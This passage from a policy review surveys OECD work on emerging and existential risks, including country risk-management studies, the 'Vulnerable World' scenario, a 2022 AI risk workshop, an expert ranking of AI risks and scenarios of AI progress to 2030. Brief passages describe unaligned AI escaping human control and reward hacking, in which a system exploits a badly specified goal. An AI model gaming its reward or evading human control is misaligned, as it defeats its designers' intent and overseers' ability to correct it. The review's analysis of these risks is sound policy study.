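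Israel has the strongest link between risk assessment and action. Its National Emergency Management Authority combines the assessments of different agencies into one document, which becomes binding on every ministry once the cabinet approves it. The energy ministry then compares each scenario with a minimum level of service and uses the shortfall to decide what to build or buy. But the OECD's *Country case study* on Israel could not establish how the ranking of risks leads to a ranking of recommendations, or how recommendations lead to proportionate budgets.

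In the United States, even the identification of emerging risks is only "progressing". The Department of Homeland Security has no single office that assesses risks across its whole field, and a pilot project with the research organisation RAND took three to four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks. What happens to a risk once it is identified depends largely on attention from senior leaders. AI became a priority for the department after a White House executive order in 2023, but there is no regular process for incorporating newly identified risks into policy and budgets.

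The OECD calls this weak link a consistent challenge across the four countries. Its *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* quotes an American official's explanation that leaders hesitate to accept a new responsibility when it comes without resources and they expect to be blamed if they fail. If the official is right, better scanning will not help much, because it identifies more risks without giving anyone a reason to take responsibility for them.

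The ratings themselves are less reliable. The OECD's Secretariat both built the scale and did the grading, and four countries are too few to represent the membership. The American study covers only DHS and is based on two interviews, and the Korean study is based on a single group interview. In Ireland, the questionnaire suggested regular exercises with reviews afterwards, but a senior official later said in an interview that they knew of none. Israel is "leading" or higher in most aspects according to the OECD's text, but in only three of seven steps according to its summary table. Israel's top mark for identifying risks is also hard to reconcile with the failure of its military intelligence, one of the system's main sources, to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Officials were describing their own systems, which probably raised the grades. They had less reason to exaggerate the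 gap between identifying risks and managing them, so the evidence for that gap is more believable than the grades.

Ireland is also the clearest case of a government using the Framework. In a statement recorded by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024), the responsible minister described new research at Dublin City University meant to add horizon scanning to an assessment of 22 key risks. The researchers designed a reporting template that covers the second, third, fourth and sixth steps, and departments have used it since June 2024. At each meeting of the emergency planning task force, departments say whether an emerging risk should come off the list, stay on it or move to formal assessment. This allows risks missing from the grid to be added. In South Korea, local pilot projects have begun using a maturity model and have already exposed overlapping responsibilities. The study's evidence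 ends in 2024, so it cannot show whether other governments adopted the Framework in 2025 and 2026.

### Extreme risks and the limits of a national procedure

Three years before the Framework, *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) examined why governments neglect the largest dangers. The paper, published in the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly*, named seven problems: anticipation, centralisation, co-ordination, politicisation, transparency, adaptation and accountability.

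The Framework helps most with anticipation and adaptation. Boyd and Wilson wanted planners to think about harmful conditions, such as blocked sunlight or a loss of electricity, whatever the cause, as DHS's plans for a power cut do. They also wanted openness, and complained that New Zealand kept its risk register secret and that the British one mentioned AI once, in passing. Britain later created a separate AI risk register, in 2023, and South Korea publishes its reports on emerging risks twice a year.

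Centralisation and accountability are harder. Boyd and Wilson argue that giving extreme risks to individual departments will never be enough, because departments are busy with daily business and each thinks its own risks important. Ireland relies on lead departments, and the OECD found no standard procedure there for emerging risks that cross departmental boundaries. Boyd and Wilson also argue that national registers may omit the few worst catastrophes, and with them almost all the risk, because those catastrophes could do so much more harm than everything else. A government could list such a catastrophe at the first step, but by the seventh the risk is back in the ordinary national process, where low probability and harm to other countries count against it.

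They propose a central body that is independent of day-to-day politics but still accountable. The American evidence supports their diagnosis, since a risk that gains priority because leaders notice it can lose priority when their attention shifts. Israel's experience complicates the proposal because its emergency authority has no statutory power over ministries. An official told the OECD that the authority could give its list legal force only by going to the cabinet. An independent body could keep attention on a neglected risk for decades, but it would still need ministers to assign the work and fund it.

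## Existential risk and artificial intelligence in OECD foresight

In 2021, Boyd and Wilson urged governments to plan for the worst catastrophes. The same year, the Strategic Foresight Unit asked the OECD itself to consider similar risks. Its report, *Global Scenarios 2035*, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, describes three futures that would change the organisation's purpose. In one, the world has split into separate digital blocs. In another, most human contact takes place in virtual reality. The third, "Vulnerable World", is about existential risks, which the report defines as those that could permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential to thrive.

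### Vulnerable World

In the scenario, governments fail to agree on climate policy and rely instead on technology, which stabilises greenhouse gas emissions. But the same surge of innovation lets amateurs make deadly pathogens in home laboratories, and countries competing over AI come close to superintelligence without globally recognised safeguards. Inequality and disinformation make it harder to agree on a response.

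Cass-Beggs and colleagues identify two main dangers, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI. An engineered pandemic could be worse than any natural one because somebody might design the pathogen to kill, and the tools cost far less than a nuclear programme. Unaligned AI means systems whose values and interests do not match those of humans. If machines surpassed the human brain at learning and self-improvement, humanity could lose control of its future, and the unit saw no existing safeguard that would guarantee against this. The unit also listed a chain reaction of satellite collisions, which fits its own definition of existential risk poorly because people could live and prosper without satellites.

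The unit quoted one expert's estimate of a one in six chance of "self-inflicted extinction this century". The figure is probably from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), where it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction.

Co-operation also becomes harder in the scenario. A few countries produce most greenhouse gases and hold the nuclear weapons, so an agreement among them can prevent the worst outcomes even if others stay out. Once a single actor with modest resources can push civilisation towards collapse, one hold-out may be enough to defeat the agreement. States would then need near-unanimity and would have to accept intrusions on their sovereignty that most would previously have refused.

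This is too strong as a general rule. Suppose each of 1,000 laboratories had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of accidentally releasing a pandemic pathogen. The chance of a release somewhere would be about 10% a year. If nine in ten laboratories adopted perfect safeguards, it would fall to about 1%. That is still an alarming risk of roughly 10% over a decade, but partial co-operation would have removed most of the danger. The argument works better for deliberate attacks, because a terrorist can go to one of the hundred laboratories without the safeguards.

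It also fits biology better than AI, at least for now. Few companies can afford to train the most capable AI systems, so an agreement among a few countries could still cover most of their development. This changes once a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download. Experts the OECD later consulted disagreed about how freely developers should release such models.

The unit's list of possible actions for the OECD included "Create an OECD body for existential risks". The unit offered the list to provoke reflection and said that the ideas were not prescriptive and did not prejudge later decisions. By October 2022 the OECD had an initiative on existential risks, but it was a horizontal project that existing directorates ran jointly, rather than a new body. Cass-Beggs worked on both the scenarios and the initiative, so the suggestion may have helped lead to the initiative, though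 the OECD's account of the 2022 work does not mention the suggestion.

### The workshop of October 2022

On 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the unit and the OECD's AI team held a closed workshop on future risks from AI. It was part of the initiative, whose full title was "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". The eleven participants from outside the OECD included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Most of the others worked for organisations concerned with extreme risks, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. OECD staff at the workshop included Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria, who later co-wrote the OECD's papers on emerging critical risks.

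According to the OECD's summary, participants agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, potentially including existential ones, and that these deserved governments' attention. They thought narrow systems could pose such risks too, for example in cyber weapons or nuclear plant controls. They favoured acting early because many of the risks would grow steadily as AI became more capable and widespread, rather than arrive at a single moment when a machine became cleverer than people. They also thought existing systems already showed the problem on a small scale, as in reward hacking, where a system exploits a badly specified goal to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

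One of their expectations has held up well. They thought AI would reach a milestone when developers combined large models with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and let the resulting system act directly on the world, for instance through the internet. Agents of this kind are now in everyday use.

The participants wanted the OECD to track AI incidents, develop standards for safety and deployment, and act as a neutral authority on how large the risks were and might become. They also asked governments to start discussing long-term and extreme risks, and to limit the concentration of power in a small number of AI companies, including three whose staff were among the participants.

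The agreement is weaker evidence than the list of participants might suggest, because people who work on extreme risks from AI were always likely to agree that the subject deserves attention. They also conceded that there was very little understanding of how significant the risks were. The OECD called the meeting an initial scoping discussion and said it would seek broader input.

The foresight unit now leads a joint initiative on AI and biotechnology called "Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations". This is probably the earlier initiative renamed, since the same unit leads it, AI is again a main subject, and the titles differ only at the end. But the OECD's description does not mention the earlier title or a change of name.

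The current initiative covers benefits as well as risks, including both of the main dangers in the Vulnerable World scenario. The unit helps the OECD's working party on biotechnology study future developments, including possible misuse. With the unit's support, the OECD's Regulatory Policy Division has been mapping the international institutions and agreements that deal with global risks from new technologies, and is preparing guidance on how regulators in different countries can work together on those risks. This co-operation is more modest than the scenario called for and does not limit national sovereignty.

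### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The Expert Group on AI Futures brought in a much wider range of people. According to the OECD, the group first met on 13 July 2023 with 54 members from at least 21 countries. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi, who leads AI ethics at IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Several people from the October workshop joined, alongside staff from Microsoft, Meta and Sony and from groups such as Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights.

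Cass-Beggs was also a member, though he was no longer an OECD official. By September 2023 he was running the Global AI Risk Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

Members disagreed from the start about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible, whether it could pose an existential risk, and how much of the group's time it deserved. AGI here means AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. Members agreed to record their differences rather than force a consensus, and they were still divided in June 2024, according to the summary of the fifth meeting (OECD, 2024). Some wanted to know how governments would cope if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one said that big technology companies often drive the discussion to help them raise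 money. Another member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically while old faults, such as invented facts, remain.

The group's main work in its first year was to sort a long list of possibilities. In August 2023 the OECD began a survey in which members rated 131 items, made up of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. The OECD (2024) gave the definitions in its summary of the September meeting, where members discussed the early results. Each item received two scores from 0 to 10:

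- **Importance:** how important it is that governments focus on the item, given the size of its possible effects and their probability.
- **Actionability:** how far a group of like-minded countries could reduce the risk, secure the benefit or carry out the solution, assuming that the political will exists. The OECD suggested thinking 10 to 20 years ahead.

The OECD plotted the scores against each other. It used the label "policy opportunities" for items that scored high on both, and "heightened attention needed" for items that seemed important but hard to act on. It also calculated how much members disagreed about each item. By June 2024 the list had changed slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and the OECD was drafting a report on the ten most important of each. It published the report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*,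 on 14 November 2024.

### What a ranking can show

A survey like this shows which concerns a varied group shares and where its members disagree, which is useful to an organisation that works by consensus. It does not measure how large a risk is, and it is particularly poorly suited to catastrophic risks.

One reason is that the scale stops at 10. If a member gives a serious wave of AI-assisted fraud a 7, a catastrophe thousands of times worse can score at most three points more. Such scores cannot reflect Boyd and Wilson's argument that a few catastrophes may account for almost all the risk. Averages also hide disagreement. If ten members all give a risk a 5, the mean is the same as if five give it 10 and five give it 0. A government should respond to the split by finding out who is right, rather than treating it as a reason for moderate concern. The OECD's measure of disagreement is therefore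 as important as the ranking.

Actionability is a separate problem. Members had to assume political will, but the OECD's country studies suggest that willingness to take responsibility is often missing. They also had to think about like-minded countries, which cannot by themselves stop a race that includes their rivals.

Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit then sketched desirable and undesirable futures from items that scored in the top fifth for importance and the upper half for actionability. Requiring actionability makes sense for an exercise meant to find useful policies, but it would have excluded a grave danger that nobody knew how to reduce. Members of the group asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority. They also pointed out that people favour risks they already understand. The survey, they added, largely left out the speed of change, which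 matters because governments have more time to respond to a gradual change than to a sudden one of the same size.

### The risks closest to catastrophe

Three of the ten priority risks relate most directly to catastrophe. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, an online summary of the report, illustrates misaligned objectives with software that screens job applications and learns from past hiring to repeat old discrimination. The summary adds that the consequences could be catastrophic as systems become more autonomous. Another risk is a development race, in which companies or countries put speed before safety and release systems they have not tested properly. The third is failures in critical systems, which range from a wrong diagnosis to the collapse of financial markets or the loss of water and electricity.

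These risks can worsen one another. A supplier in a hurry might train grid software to keep costs down and sell it without checking how it behaves in a shortage. If the software then cut off hospitals because supplying them was expensive, all three risks would have contributed to the disaster.

Seven of the ten AI risks on the OECD's list are cyber attacks, disinformation, concentrated power, surveillance, governments' inability to keep up, opaque systems and inequality. Loss of human control and engineered pandemics have no separate entries. The OECD presents all ten risks as existing today, so the extreme cases appear as severe forms of familiar problems. This probably made the list easier to accept for members who doubted that AGI was coming. It also makes it easy to assume that remedies for biased hiring software would work against a system that resists human control.

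Several of the ten policy actions match these risks closely. The OECD wants governments to fund research on AI safety, require organisations to manage risks throughout a system's life, and agree on global safety standards to slow development races. It also recommends clear rules on liability, bans on some uses ("red lines"), and disclosure of how developers built and tested their models.

Liability, for example, suits ordinary harm better than catastrophe. A company that would have to pay for a $100 million accident has a strong reason to prevent it. But a company worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster. Bans and pre-release checks do not depend on anyone's ability to pay.

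Another way to act beforehand is to set a threshold, a level of risk or capability at which a developer or regulator must respond. In November 2024, the group discussed an OECD survey on thresholds. The OECD (2025) reported that 166 members of its expert network took part and 45 people responded to a public consultation. They agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. But they pointed to a lack of reliable methods for estimating risks and assessing what models can do.

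### Scenarios of AI progress to 2030

At the same meeting, members decided that their comparative advantage lay in scenarios. They wanted one set on what AI might become able to do and another on its effects in fields such as health care, education and energy. Work on capabilities would come first, since the effects depend on them. As of March 2025, the OECD (2025) planned to form sub-groups of experts to lead the detailed studies.

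The capability scenarios appeared in February 2026 in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026). The paper draws on evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts, including Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Expert Group reviewed the draft. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is a working paper and does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

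The four scenarios differ in how fast AI improves. One measure of this progress is the length of the software tasks that a leading system can complete on its own with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Software task length | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025, with close human support | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
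| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Able to carry out long professional projects on a computer | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Equal to or better than people at most or all cognitive tasks | Over 1 month | DNA sequencing costs, 2000–2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues got these task lengths by extending a measured trend. In 2025 the leading systems could manage software tasks of about two hours, and that length had been doubling every seven months. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it stays steady, doublings continue every seven months, and in the fastest scenario each takes 10% less time than the one before. At the steady rate, eight doublings take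 the length from two hours to 512 by mid-2030. That is close to 24 days only if a day means 24 hours, so the paper's "24 days" seems to mean more than three months of ordinary work.

The scenarios also use nine OECD indicators of AI ability, on which 5 corresponds roughly to human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the fastest scenario, AI systems reach 5 on everything except handling objects and controlling robots, where they reach 4. A speculative variant extends to superintelligence, which is the danger in Vulnerable World. It covers what such a system could do, but not whether people could control it.

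The experts' expectations mostly matched the two middle scenarios, but all of the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues therefore did not rule out any scenario or assign probabilities. In 2024, however, the unit had prepared a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind to estimate the probability of various AI risks and benefits and to compare experts with forecasters who had good track records. Leaving out probabilities reflects the uncertainty but makes the scenarios harder to use. A ministry deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fastest scenario would choose differently if its probability were 2% rather than 30%.

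Developments since October 2025 have overtaken some of the slower assumptions. In the stalled scenario, AI levels off soon after 2025, but capabilities kept rising through 2026. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well beyond the four hours assumed for 2030 in that scenario. In the slower-progress scenario, AI reaches researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI had already performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. However, the Olympiad is a competition for school students and does not involve research.

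In the paper's fastest scenario, AI speeds up its own development, but the evidence it presents for this is mixed. Hobbs and colleagues report that staff at leading AI companies already used AI coding assistants to develop new models. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with such assistants completed 26% more tasks. In a different trial, the assistants slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed they had worked faster. These trials predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how current tools affect developers' speed.

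It remains uncertain which scenario will describe 2030. Hobbs and colleagues expected the fastest gains in tasks whose answers are easy to check, as they often are in mathematics and coding. They were much less sure about open-ended work, social situations and robots. They also allowed for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. Even that would leave governments with far more capable systems than those of 2025.
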